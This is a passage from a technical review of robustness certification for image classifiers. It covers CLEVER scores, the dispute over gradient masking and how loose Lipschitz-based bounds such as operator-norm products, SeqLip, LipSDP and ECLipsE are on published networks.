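To compute the score for one image and one rival class, they draw 1,024 random points in a ball around the image, compute the gradient of the margin at each point by backpropagation, and keep the largest gradient norm. They repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients. Even the largest of these would underestimate the largest gradient norm in the ball unless a sample hit a point where it occurs, so they extrapolate from the maxima using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in random samples.

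The theory's central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws from the same distribution. If its distribution, suitably rescaled, settles down as the number of draws grows, it has to belong to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because its values have a finite upper limit, as the gradient norms do when the Lipschitz constant is finite. Its cumulative distribution function is

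G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a.

Here a is the distribution's upper limit, and b and c set its scale and shape. Weng and colleagues fit the three parameters to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood and use the fitted a as the local Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score is the margin divided by a, or the radius of the ball if that is smaller. If the attacker may aim for any class, the score is the smallest of those calculated for each rival class.

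They checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the observed maxima depart from the fitted distribution. For nearly all images, the test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution at the 5% level. This is some evidence that the distribution fits well within the range of the 500 maxima, but weaker evidence about the upper limit a, which is extrapolated beyond them.

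CLEVER scores were often close to the distortions that attacks found. For random target classes on two ImageNet classifiers, the average ℓ2 score was 0.299 for ResNet-50 and 0.466 for Inception-v3, while the average distortion from the CW attack was 0.647 and 0.595, respectively. These gaps are far smaller than the one the reviewer described for Peck and colleagues' bounds, but CLEVER scores are not guaranteed lower bounds.

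The CLEVER score was sometimes too high to be a valid lower bound, which can never exceed the size of an adversarial change that an attack has found. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the CW attack's ℓ2 distortion for 25% of the images when the target was the least likely class, and for 15% when it was the runner-up. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, a smaller ImageNet classifier, the figures were at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. On their smaller networks, it could be large. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score against the runner-up class was 0.599, more than twice the attack's average distortion of 0.262.

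The one-input network from earlier shows how sampling can miss a steep slope. Suppose the network receives 3,072 numbers, as many as there are colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, but only the first affects the margin. Every number starts at 0 and can take any value. The slope is 10 wherever the first number exceeds 1. In an ℓ2 ball of radius 5, the radius that Weng and colleagues used, fewer than one in 10²⁸ uniformly chosen points lie in that region, because a random displacement in so many dimensions moves each coordinate only a little. All 512,000 samples would almost certainly show a slope of 1, and the score would be 4 instead of at most 1.3. An attack that follows the gradient would move straight along the first coordinate and cross the boundary. Trained networks are presumably less lopsided, but sampling can still miss the unusual directions that an attacker looks for.

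The second-order version of CLEVER samples Hessian norms in the same way. Weng and colleagues compared the two versions in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, using a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with tanh activations:

| Target class | First-order score | Second-order score | CW attack distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.101 |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.264 |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.310 |

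All of these are average ℓ2 distances. The second-order score was larger for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when it was a random class. This fits the formula, because the curvature term grows with the square of the distance, so it matters least when the boundary is near.

### The dispute over gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking is anything that makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without making the network more robust. It was already well known for making attacks fail and defences look better than they are, and Goodfellow argued that it also makes CLEVER overestimate robustness.

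His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The staircase rounds each pixel to a multiple of 1/255, so the network receives almost the same image and makes almost the same predictions. But the staircase is flat between jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every randomly chosen point. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant and gives it a very high score, even though small changes to the image fool it as easily as before.

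CLEVER requires a Lipschitz continuous function, so Goodfellow replaced the staircase's vertical jumps with steep ramps. Making the ramps narrower makes the chance of sampling a point on one of them as small as we like. For a 3,072-value image and 512,000 samples, the ramps must take up no more than about a ten-billionth of each step for the sampling to be likely to miss them. By contrast, the sampling fails on the network in the previous example with a slope of just 10.

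Goodfellow also pointed out that computers round numbers to a finite number of bits, so a function that is smooth in theory changes in tiny steps in software. For example, the gradient of a saturated sigmoid unit can round to exactly zero. CLEVER doesn't detect this, so someone who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the measurement failed.

Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the method is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. They compute gradients of the raw class scores to avoid softmax saturation, and expect that sampling many points around the image will usually escape a small region with masked gradients. They compute these gradients by backpropagation, so they don't need to detect tiny differences between rounded outputs.

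Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles a staircase or another known transformation that can't be differentiated. It applies the transformation as usual on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it treats the transformation as if it had left the image unchanged, which is roughly true of rounding or mild compression. This recovers the gradient of the network behind the transformation.

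Weng and colleagues tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with 100 randomly chosen images. The average ℓ2 score for random target classes was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 when they reduced each colour value to 3 bits, and 0.278 when they applied JPEG compression. The transformations did not inflate the scores, and the researchers concluded that their method had dealt with Goodfellow's concerns.

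BPDA deals with the staircase, provided that the designer knows it is there. Goodfellow had already noted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if its user knew what was destroying the gradients and could remove it. His point that CLEVER can fail silently still stands, because taking gradients of the raw scores avoids saturation in the final softmax but not in hidden units, and BPDA can only correct for a transformation that someone has identified. The Inception-v3 scores that exceeded the attack distortions came from a public pretrained network with no staircase or other added defence. Turning CLEVER's estimate into a certificate would require proving an upper limit on the gradient throughout the ball. Later methods do this for deep ReLU networks by working out which units can switch on or off there.

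## How far the bounds fall below the true distortion

*Towards Fast Computation* (Weng et al.) measures how loose the operator-norm bound is on six trained, fully connected ReLU networks. It compares the bound for a set of test images with the smallest distortions that attacks find on the same images. The attack's distortion was from about 5 times to several million times the bound, depending on the network and the norm.

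### Six networks in three norms

Three of the networks classified MNIST digits and had two, three or four layers of 1,024 units. The other three classified CIFAR-10 photographs and had five or six layers of 2,048 units, or seven layers of 1,024. Weng and colleagues trained each network with several learning rates and several strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. They did not train these six networks for robustness.

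Each result is an average over 100 test images, excluding any that the network misclassified. The attack's target for each image was a random wrong class, and the lower bound was the operator-norm bound for that class. The upper bound in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms came from 3,000 iterations of the CW attack, which in ℓ∞ usually found smaller changes than projected gradient descent, a standard iterative attack. In ℓ1, the upper bound came from 2,000 iterations of EAD, an attack that looks for changes with a small ℓ1 norm.

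The looseness factor in the last column is the average attack distortion divided by the average bound.

| Norm | Network | Operator-norm bound | Best attack | Looseness factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | MNIST, 2 layers | 0.40201 | 1.8779 | 4.7 |
| ℓ2 | MNIST, 3 layers | 0.10233 | 2.0387 | 20 |
| ℓ2 | MNIST, 4 layers | 0.17734 | 1.8921 | 11 |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00333 | 0.9497 | 285 |
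| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.01079 | 0.7635 | 71 |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.00029 | 0.9730 | 3,400 |
| ℓ∞ | MNIST, 2 layers | 0.00263 | 0.1291 | 49 |
| ℓ∞ | MNIST, 3 layers | 0.00007 | 0.1484 | about 2,000 |
| ℓ∞ | MNIST, 4 layers | 0.00001 | 0.1303 | about 13,000 |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00000 | 0.02351 | over 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.00000 | 0.01866 | over 3,700 |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.00000 | 0.0218 | over 4,300 |
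| ℓ1 | MNIST, 2 layers | 0.35957 | 17.259 | 48 |
| ℓ1 | MNIST, 3 layers | 0.01133 | 17.796 | 1,600 |
| ℓ1 | MNIST, 4 layers | 0.00183 | 17.200 | 9,400 |
| ℓ1 | CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00000 | 21.643 | over 4 million |
| ℓ1 | CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 0.00000 | 17.160 | over 3 million |
| ℓ1 | CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 0.00000 | 22.180 | over 4 million |

Some of these factors are rough because Weng and colleagues give the bounds to only five decimal places. A bound reported as 0.00001 could be between 0.000005 and 0.000015, so the factor of 13,000 could be as low as 8,700 or as high as 26,000. Assuming ordinary rounding, a bound reported as 0.00000 is below 0.000005, and the minimum factors for CIFAR-10 are calculated from that limit. In another part of the experiment, where the target was the least likely class, the five-layer network's average ℓ1 bound was 0.00001 rather than 0.00000. The attack's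 distortion was 34.5, so that factor is also in the millions.

Dividing the average distortion by the average bound can obscure much looser bounds on individual images. Suppose an attack finds adversarial examples at distance 1 from each of two images, whose lower bounds are 0.1 and 0.001. The distortion is 10 times the bound for the first image and 1,000 times the bound for the second, but the ratio of the averages is only about 20, because the larger bound makes up almost all of the average bound.

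The bounds are easier to interpret in 8-bit pixel steps. On the two-layer MNIST network, an ℓ2 bound of 0.402 guarantees that the prediction survives any change that moves each of the 784 pixels by up to three steps. This guarantee is useful, even though the distortion found by the attack was nearly five times as large. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the ℓ2 bound of 0.00029 is less than a tenth of one step in a single colour value, so the guarantee covers no 8-bit image except the original.

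*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) compares nine families of certification methods and marks only the global Lipschitz bound as giving trivial results. This judgment is fair for the CIFAR-10 networks but too harsh for the MNIST networks in the ℓ2 norm.

### The choice of norm

On the four-layer MNIST network, the looseness factor is 11 in the ℓ2 norm and around 10,000 in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. All three comparisons use the same kind of networks, images and target classes, so most of the difference comes from the norms of the weight matrices. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ bounds use column and row sums of absolute weights, which can be far larger than the largest singular value, used in the ℓ2 bound, when a layer has a thousand units.

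We can avoid much of this difference by computing the bound in ℓ2 and converting it to ℓ∞. If no pixel of a 784-pixel image changes by more than ε, the Euclidean length of the change is at most √784 × ε, or 28ε. An ℓ2 bound of 0.177 therefore gives an ℓ∞ bound of 0.177/28, or about 0.0063. Using the ℓ∞ operator norms directly gives only 0.00001, so the conversion reduces the looseness factor on the four-layer network from about 13,000 to about 21.

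The ℓ1 norm of a change is never smaller than its Euclidean length, so the same 0.177 is also a valid ℓ1 bound. It is nearly a hundred times the direct ℓ1 bound and reduces the factor from 9,400 to 97.

Weng and colleagues computed each bound directly in its own norm. Their ℓ1 and ℓ∞ figures are correct for that method, but converting a bound from another norm gives a stronger guarantee from the same weight matrices. The converted bounds are still loose for the deeper networks, with an ℓ1 factor of about 76,000 on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

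### Depth

Weng and colleagues observe that the operator-norm bound quickly goes down to 0 as networks get deeper. This fits the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ results on MNIST, where the looseness factor rises with each added layer. It fits the ℓ2 results less well. There the factor falls from 20 to 11 between three and four layers and from 285 to 71 between five and six, then rises to 3,400 at seven.

One possible reason is that they chose the weight decay separately for each network, based on its accuracy, from values that differed by up to a factor of 10,000. A deeper network may therefore have had a much stronger penalty on its weights than a shallower one, which would make its operator norms smaller. There is only one network of each depth, so we can't separate the effect of depth from that of weight decay.

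The jump from 11 to 285 between the four-layer and five-layer networks is even harder to attribute to depth, because the dataset and layer width also change. The seven-layer network returns to the narrower layers.

Small losses compound with depth. If we spread each ℓ2 factor evenly over the network's layers, the loss per layer is only a factor of 1.8 to 3.2. A loss of 1.8 per layer gives the factor of 11 for four layers, and 3.2 gives about 3,400 for seven. A modest difference in how well the operator norm describes each layer can therefore matter as much as a few extra layers.

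### The choice of target

Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the runner-up class and the least likely class as targets. On MNIST, this hardly changed the ℓ2 looseness factors. For the two-layer network, they were 4.9 for the runner-up, 4.7 for a random class and 4.3 for the least likely class. The least likely class is harder to reach, but the margin over it is also larger, so both the attack's distortion and the bound roughly doubled.

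The factors varied more on CIFAR-10. For the seven-layer network, the ℓ2 factor was about 2,000 for the runner-up and 3,600 for the least likely class.

For two of the networks, Weng and colleagues also measured untargeted robustness, which allows the attack to end in any wrong class. The three-layer MNIST network had an ℓ2 factor of 17, close to its targeted results. The five-layer CIFAR-10 network had a factor of about 700, compared with 242 when the target was the runner-up class. The attack's distortion was almost the same, at 0.378 for the runner-up class and 0.370 untargeted, but the average bound fell from 0.00156 to 0.00053. Some drop is expected, because the untargeted bound is the smallest over all rival classes, but it isn't clear why the drop was so large.

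### Could weak attacks explain the gap?

If the attacks missed much closer adversarial examples, the bounds would be tighter than these factors suggest. Weng and colleagues checked this on two toy MNIST networks with only 20 units per layer, which are small enough for the exact solver Reluplex. It computed the true minimum distortion in the ℓ∞ norm, again averaged over 100 images:

| Network | Target class | Exact minimum | CW attack | Attack's excess |
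|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | Runner-up | 0.04145 | 0.04384 | 6% |
| 2 layers | Random | 0.07765 | 0.08060 | 4% |
| 2 layers | Least likely | 0.11711 | 0.1224 | 5% |
| 3 layers | Runner-up | 0.04234 | 0.04786 | 13% |
| 3 layers | Random | 0.06824 | 0.08114 | 19% |
| 3 layers | Least likely | 0.10449 | 0.11213 | 7% |

Even an excess of 19% would only reduce a looseness factor of 49 to 41. But the excess was larger with three layers than with two, and these toy networks are much smaller than those with 1,024 units per layer. The check also covers only ℓ∞. Weng and colleagues did not list the operator-norm bound for the toy networks, so their results don't show how far it falls below the exact minimum.

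Reluplex is too slow to extend the check to larger networks. Its average time per image was at most six minutes on the two-layer toy network, but between 4.7 and 12.6 hours on the three-layer one, and it was infeasible on all six of the larger networks. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) also compared the operator-norm bound with attacks on larger networks, and again Reluplex could not finish in a reasonable time on any of them.

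Comparing the operator-norm bound with other certified lower bounds can also rule out weak attacks as the whole explanation. Weng and colleagues computed such bounds for the same networks, using methods that account for which ReLUs can switch. The true minimum distortion is at least as large as the best of these bounds, so the operator-norm bound is too small by at least the ratio of that best bound to it. A stronger attack could not reduce this ratio.

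In the ℓ2 norm, this guaranteed factor is 1.9 for the two-layer MNIST network, 4.9 for the three-layer one, and about 200 for the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The operator-norm bound on the CIFAR-10 network is therefore very loose however good the attack is, although we can't say whether the true factor is closer to 200 or 3,400.

The gap is less certain for the four-layer MNIST network. The best other certificate is 0.189, so the true minimum distortion is guaranteed to be only at least 1.07 times the operator-norm bound of 0.177. The factor is near 11 only if the attack's distortion of 1.89 is close to the true minimum. The CLEVER score of 1.42 would put the factor at about 8. CLEVER can overestimate, but it would have to do so by a large margin for the operator-norm bound to be nearly tight.

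### AlexNet and GoogLeNet

For large convolutional networks, Lipschitz constants are easier to compare than distances. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) studied pretrained versions of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a deeper image classifier whose modules run several convolutions in parallel. They analyzed the layers of each network up to the last convolutional layer, which together turn an image into a feature vector.

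AlexNet's five convolutional layers had ℓ2 norms of 0.26, 6.8, 6.5, 13.4 and 16.1, whose product is 2.51 × 10³. The corresponding bounds from Szegedy and colleagues, for their copy of AlexNet, have a product of about 16,000. Zou and colleagues treated GoogLeNet as 21 layers, counting each of its nine modules as two. The norms of these layers were between 2.2 and 7.6, all smaller than AlexNet's last two, but their product is 9.67 × 10¹².

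Zou and colleagues then drew a million random pairs of photographs from ImageNet, the dataset both networks were trained on. For each pair, they divided the distance between the two feature vectors by the distance between the two images. The largest ratio was 7.32 × 10⁻³ for AlexNet and 4.84 × 10⁻² for GoogLeNet. The product of norms is about 340,000 times as large for AlexNet and 200 trillion times as large for GoogLeNet.

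These two factors greatly overstate how loose the product is as a bound on the Lipschitz constant. The constant is the largest ratio over all pairs of inputs, including nearly identical ones, whereas two random photographs are far apart. Suppose a function of one variable rises with slope 10 over a stretch of length 0.1 and is flat elsewhere. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, but two points 100 apart on either side of the rise give a ratio of 0.01. Random pairs are also unlikely to differ in the direction the network is most sensitive to, much as CLEVER's random samples can miss a steep slope.

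Zou and colleagues found this themselves when they computed AlexNet's Jacobian at 500 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they deleted the rows and columns belonging to units that the ReLUs or max-pooling had switched off, multiplied the remaining matrices, and took the largest singular value. The highest across all the photographs was 1.44, about 200 times the largest ratio from the million pairs. They confirmed this slope by moving an image a short way in its steepest direction and measuring the change in the features. The ratio of that change to the size of the step approached the singular value only when the step was very small.

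AlexNet's true Lipschitz constant is thus at least 1.44, so the product of norms is at most about 1,700 times too large, rather than 340,000. Zou and colleagues thought 1.44 was close to the true value, partly because 50 photographs of one kind of fish gave the same range of slopes as the full set of 500. This is weak evidence, because a search for the steepest point might find an image unlike any of these photographs.

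The reported local slopes are for AlexNet. If random pairs also underestimated GoogLeNet's Lipschitz constant by a factor of 200, its product would still be about a trillion times too large, but the error may differ between the two networks.

They also removed the ReLUs and sampled pairs again to see how much the ReLUs contribute. The largest ratio rose about 12-fold for AlexNet, to 0.0908, and about 23,000-fold for GoogLeNet, to 1,100. This suggests that the ReLUs limit the growth of differences much more in GoogLeNet, the deeper network. The product of norms was still almost nine billion times GoogLeNet's largest ratio without ReLUs. Like the first comparison, this one has the weakness of relying on distant pairs.

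None of these figures measures how far a bound falls below the true distortion, because Zou and colleagues left out the fully connected layers that compute the class scores. They did measure how far each of 50 images had to move in its steepest direction before AlexNet changed its label. The distance was around 1,000 in the ℓ2 norm with pixel values from 0 to 255, or roughly 1% of the length of the image vector. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 2.5 levels per colour value. At such distances the features had changed far less than they would have if they had kept changing at the rate given by the slope at the original image. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) later compared certified distances with attacks for AlexNet and VGG-16, a deeper convolutional classifier.

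### Newer architectures

The networks in these experiments are small or old by current standards, and the results vary so widely that it would be unwise to extrapolate a factor from them to a modern classifier. The factor can differ fourfold between two networks of similar depth in the same norm, and going from six to seven layers on CIFAR-10 raised the ℓ2 factor almost fiftyfold.

Self-attention in a standard transformer has no finite global Lipschitz constant, so any looseness factor would depend on both the network and the limit placed on the size of the input.

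Some of the looseness in such bounds also comes from using needlessly large constants for individual operations. Luo and colleagues note that earlier work gave the softmax, which self-attention uses to turn scores into weights, an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1. They prove that the exact value is 1/2 and confirm it numerically. Using the older value makes a product of Lipschitz constants too large by a factor of 2 for each softmax it includes.

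## What is lost by multiplying layer norms

The operator-norm bound divides the margin by a number that can be far larger than the slope the input meets on its way to the decision boundary. Several other constants lie between that slope and the product of norms, and they form a chain:

gradient norm at the input ≤ local Lipschitz constant ≤ global Lipschitz constant ≤ all-patterns constant ≤ product of operator norms.

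The all-patterns constant is the largest gradient norm over every assignment of on and off to the ReLUs, including assignments that no input produces. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, call it the formal global Lipschitz constant and note that most work on global constants studies it. The product of norms is larger still, because it multiplies the maximum stretch of every layer, even when the previous layer cannot output the change that the next layer stretches most.

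The small network with margin g = ReLU(3x₁ − 6) + 3 ReLU(x₂ + 2) − 3 shows how much each step loosens the bound. At (0, 0) the gradient is (0, 3), with length 3, and it stays the same throughout the ball of radius 1. Where both units are on, the gradient is (3, 3), with length √18 ≈ 4.24. No other activation pattern gives a longer gradient, so 4.24 is both the global constant and the all-patterns constant. The product of norms is 9.49, so multiplying the norms loosens the bound by a factor of 2.24. The remaining factor of 4.24/3 ≈ 1.41 in the total ℓ2 looseness of 3.16 comes from using the steepest slope anywhere instead of the slope along the shortest path to the boundary.

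### Misaligned singular vectors

Every matrix W has a unit vector v that it stretches most, called its first right singular vector. The direction of Wv is its first left singular vector, u. When all the ReLUs are on, the norm of two layers combined equals the product of their norms only if the first layer's u is the same as the second layer's v, up to sign.

In the small network, the first matrix stretches x₁ the most, by a factor of 3, and sends it to the first hidden unit. The second matrix is the row (1, 3), so it gives most weight to the second hidden unit. Changing x₁ alone by 1 therefore changes the output by only 3. An input change of length 1 changes the output most, by 4.24, when it moves both inputs equally.

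Some of this loss comes from how the weights are scaled, not from the function the network computes. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so we can multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing any output. If we divide the first unit's incoming weight by √3, multiply the second's by √3, and adjust the biases and outgoing weights to match, the two layers have norms √3 and √6, and their product is √18, which equals the all-patterns constant. Rescaling usually can't remove the whole loss, because larger weight matrices also mix the units.

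### SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux analysed the misalignment between layers. They first extended the norm product to any network built from differentiable operations, using an algorithm called AutoLip that multiplies Lipschitz constants along each path and adds them where paths meet. For a plain feedforward network, AutoLip gives the ordinary norm product.

Their second algorithm, SeqLip, keeps some information about direction. It writes each weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are singular vectors and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values. With three weight matrices, the Jacobian becomes

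U₃Σ₃V₃ᵀ D₂ U₂Σ₂V₂ᵀ D₁ U₁Σ₁V₁ᵀ.

The outermost matrices U₃ and V₁ᵀ don't affect the norm. SeqLip splits the middle Σ₂ into two square roots and cuts the product between them:

‖W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁‖ ≤ ‖Σ₃V₃ᵀD₂U₂Σ₂^½‖ · ‖Σ₂^½V₂ᵀD₁U₁Σ₁‖.

Each factor now contains the activation pattern of only one layer, so we can maximise the factors separately. For three hidden layers of 20 units, this reduces the number of patterns to check from 2⁶⁰, about a billion billion, to about three million. The small network has only one hidden layer and therefore one factor, so SeqLip gives the all-patterns constant of 4.24.

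To estimate how much SeqLip can improve on the product of layer norms, Scaman and Virmaux considered matrices with one singular value far larger than the rest. The loss between two layers then depends only on the sum of σᵢuᵢvᵢ over the hidden units, where u is the first layer's output direction, v is the direction that the second layer stretches most, and σᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. With every unit on, this sum is the dot product u·v, which for independent random directions is typically about 1/√n, where n is the number of units. The worst activation pattern keeps only the units for which uᵢvᵢ is positive, which makes the sum much larger. As the width grows, this sum approaches 1/π, the average of the positive part of the product of two independent standard normal variables.

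Under these assumptions, the norm product is too large by a factor of π at every layer of ReLUs. A network with five weight matrices has four such layers, so its norm product is too large by a factor of π⁴ ≈ 97. Scaman and Virmaux describe this as the best improvement one can hope for, but the gap can be larger. If the first matrix has rows (100, 0) and (0, 1) and the second is the row (1, 100), the product of norms is about 10,000 and the all-patterns constant is 141, so the product is 71 times larger with only one layer of ReLUs.

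The guaranteed saving depends heavily on the assumption about singular values. Scaman and Virmaux's theorem also covers matrices whose second singular value is a fraction r of the first. If we put r = 0.1 into their formula and keep the random directions, the saving drops from 3.14 to about 1.85 per layer of ReLUs. Above about r = 0.41, the theorem guarantees no saving.

They then trained networks with 20 units per layer on a synthetic function of two variables. With only two inputs, a grid search over the input space comes close to the true Lipschitz constant.

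| Weight layers | AutoLip (norm product) | SeqLip | Grid search | AutoLip ÷ SeqLip | SeqLip ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 2.3 | 20 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 7.8 | 144 |

The norm product of the ten-layer network is about 1,100 times the steepest slope in the grid search. SeqLip removes a factor of 7.8, or about 1.26 per ReLU layer, far less than π. The remaining factor of 144 may arise because SeqLip still multiplies separate factors, which can miss how layers align over longer stretches of the network, or because it allows activation patterns that no input produces.

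On convolutional networks trained on MNIST, SeqLip's upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was lower than the product of layer norms by a factor of 2 with four layers and 5.4 with ten. For AlexNet, SeqLip reduced the bound from 3.62 × 10⁷ to 5.45 × 10⁶. Scaman and Virmaux left open whether such bounds are close to AlexNet's true Lipschitz constant.

The exact version of SeqLip gives a valid upper bound, but the layers in these larger networks are too wide to try every pattern. Scaman and Virmaux instead used gradient ascent to look for the worst one. The search may miss it, and the result could then be too small to be a valid bound. On networks small enough to check, the error was at most 1%, but that doesn't prove the error is as small for AlexNet. They also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer.

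### Bounding all layers together

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduces LipSDP, a method that looks for a single algebraic proof covering every layer instead of splitting the network into layers. It uses the fact that if a ReLU unit's input changes by a, its output changes by some t between 0 and a, so t(a − t) is never negative.

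In the small network, let the inputs change by δ₁ and δ₂ and the outputs of the hidden units by t₁ and t₂. The inputs to the two units change by 3δ₁ and δ₂, and the margin changes by t₁ + 3t₂. For all values of these four variables,

18(δ₁² + δ₂²) − (t₁ + 3t₂)² = 4t₁(3δ₁ − t₁) + 36t₂(δ₂ − t₂) + 18(δ₁ − t₁/3)² + 18(δ₂ − t₂)² + (t₁ − 3t₂)².

The first two terms on the right can't be negative, because of the fact about ReLUs, and the other three are squares, so the left side is never negative. The margin therefore changes by at most √18 times the length of the input change. This proves the constant 4.24 without listing any activation patterns.

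The multipliers here are 4 and 36, but for a larger network a computer has to find them. LipSDP searches for the non-negative multipliers that give the smallest provable constant. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. Solvers can find its global optimum.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier for each hidden unit. LipSDP-Layer has one for each layer, which makes it faster but less accurate. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers for pairs of units and was meant to be the most accurate.

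### Which versions of LipSDP are valid

LipSDP-Network does not always give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, a finding Wang and colleagues credit to Pauli and colleagues. The pair constraints wrongly assume that when the inputs of two units change by the same amount, their outputs do too. If one unit is on and the other is well below its threshold, raising both inputs by 1 changes the outputs by 1 and 0. The lemma behind the pair constraints is therefore false, and a bound that relies on it can be too small.

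LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer don't use this lemma. Wang and colleagues rederived LipSDP-Neuron by a different route, which supports its validity. They also proved that, for a network with one hidden layer, its bound is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the all-patterns constant. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP. They did not prove such a ratio for deeper networks.

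Because of the error, LipSDP-Network may underestimate the Lipschitz constant. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that its bounds almost coincided with a simple lower bound, the norm of the plain product of the weight matrices, but this doesn't show that LipSDP is accurate. They reached a similar conclusion with LipSDP-Neuron on MNIST networks with five hidden layers, and that result still stands. However, the plain product is the Jacobian with every ReLU on, and there may be no input that switches them all on. Its norm is therefore a lower bound on the all-patterns constant, but not necessarily on the true Lipschitz constant.

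Another disagreement concerns an older bound by Combettes and Pesquet, which Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive in a simplified form. They write each activation matrix as D = ½(I + Z), where I is the identity matrix and Z has norm at most 1. With one hidden layer this gives

‖W₂DW₁‖ ≤ ½(‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖),

which is the average of the norm of the product and the product of the norms. Every further layer of ReLUs doubles the number of terms to average, so the calculation soon becomes too long.

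Fazlyab and colleagues found LipSDP-Neuron tighter than CPLip, the software for this bound. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, reported the opposite. On small random networks, their CPLip constants were little more than half as large as their LipSDP-Neuron constants. But for a network with one hidden layer, CPLip's formula can't give less than half the product of the layer norms, and all five of their CPLip results for such networks are between 45% and 47% of that product. Doubling these five results gives their LipSDP-Layer results to within 0.001. The most likely explanation is therefore that the CPLip results are missing a factor of two, and correcting this would make LipSDP-Neuron the tighter method in both papers.

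### Larger networks

LipSDP's running time grows steeply with the number of units. In Fazlyab and colleagues' tests on networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for 500 units and 12 minutes for 3,000. They processed a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their constants. This brings back the loss from misalignment wherever two pieces meet.

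Later methods split the optimisation problem into smaller ones without treating the parts of the network as independent. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces LipSDP's single large matrix constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, using the fact that most of the matrix's entries are zero. The method has a parameter that can be adjusted to tighten the estimates, but according to Xu and Sivaranjani, the bounds are valid only when it is set to zero.

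Xu and Sivaranjani's own method, ECLipsE, works through the network one layer at a time. The norm product passes a single number from each layer to the next, the largest factor by which any change can have grown. ECLipsE passes a matrix that records how much growth is possible in each direction. It chooses each layer's multipliers using the next weight matrix, so they may not be the best combination for the whole network. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula.

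On the small network, the methods give these results:

| Method | Lipschitz constant | Certified ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 9.49 | 0.32 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 7.20 | 0.42 |
| Combettes and Pesquet | 6.87 | 0.44 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 6.44 | 0.47 |
| SeqLip, LipSDP-Neuron, ECLipsE | 4.24 | 0.71 |

The true distance is 1, so even the best of these methods leaves a factor of 1.41.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested ECLipsE on random networks with four inputs and one output. They drew the weights from a normal distribution and rescaled each layer to a random norm between 0.4 and 1.8. The table gives the resulting constants as fractions of the norm product.

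| Layers | Units per layer | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 1,000 | over 30 minutes | 0.91 |

ECLipsE's bound was very close to LipSDP-Neuron's on every network that both could handle, so choosing the multipliers layer by layer loosens the bound only slightly. ECLipsE-Fast took only 16 seconds on a network with 50 layers of 1,000 units. But the improvement over the norm product is small. Even with 100 layers of 80 units, ECLipsE reduces the constant by a factor of only 1.8, and the reduction shrinks as the layers get wider.

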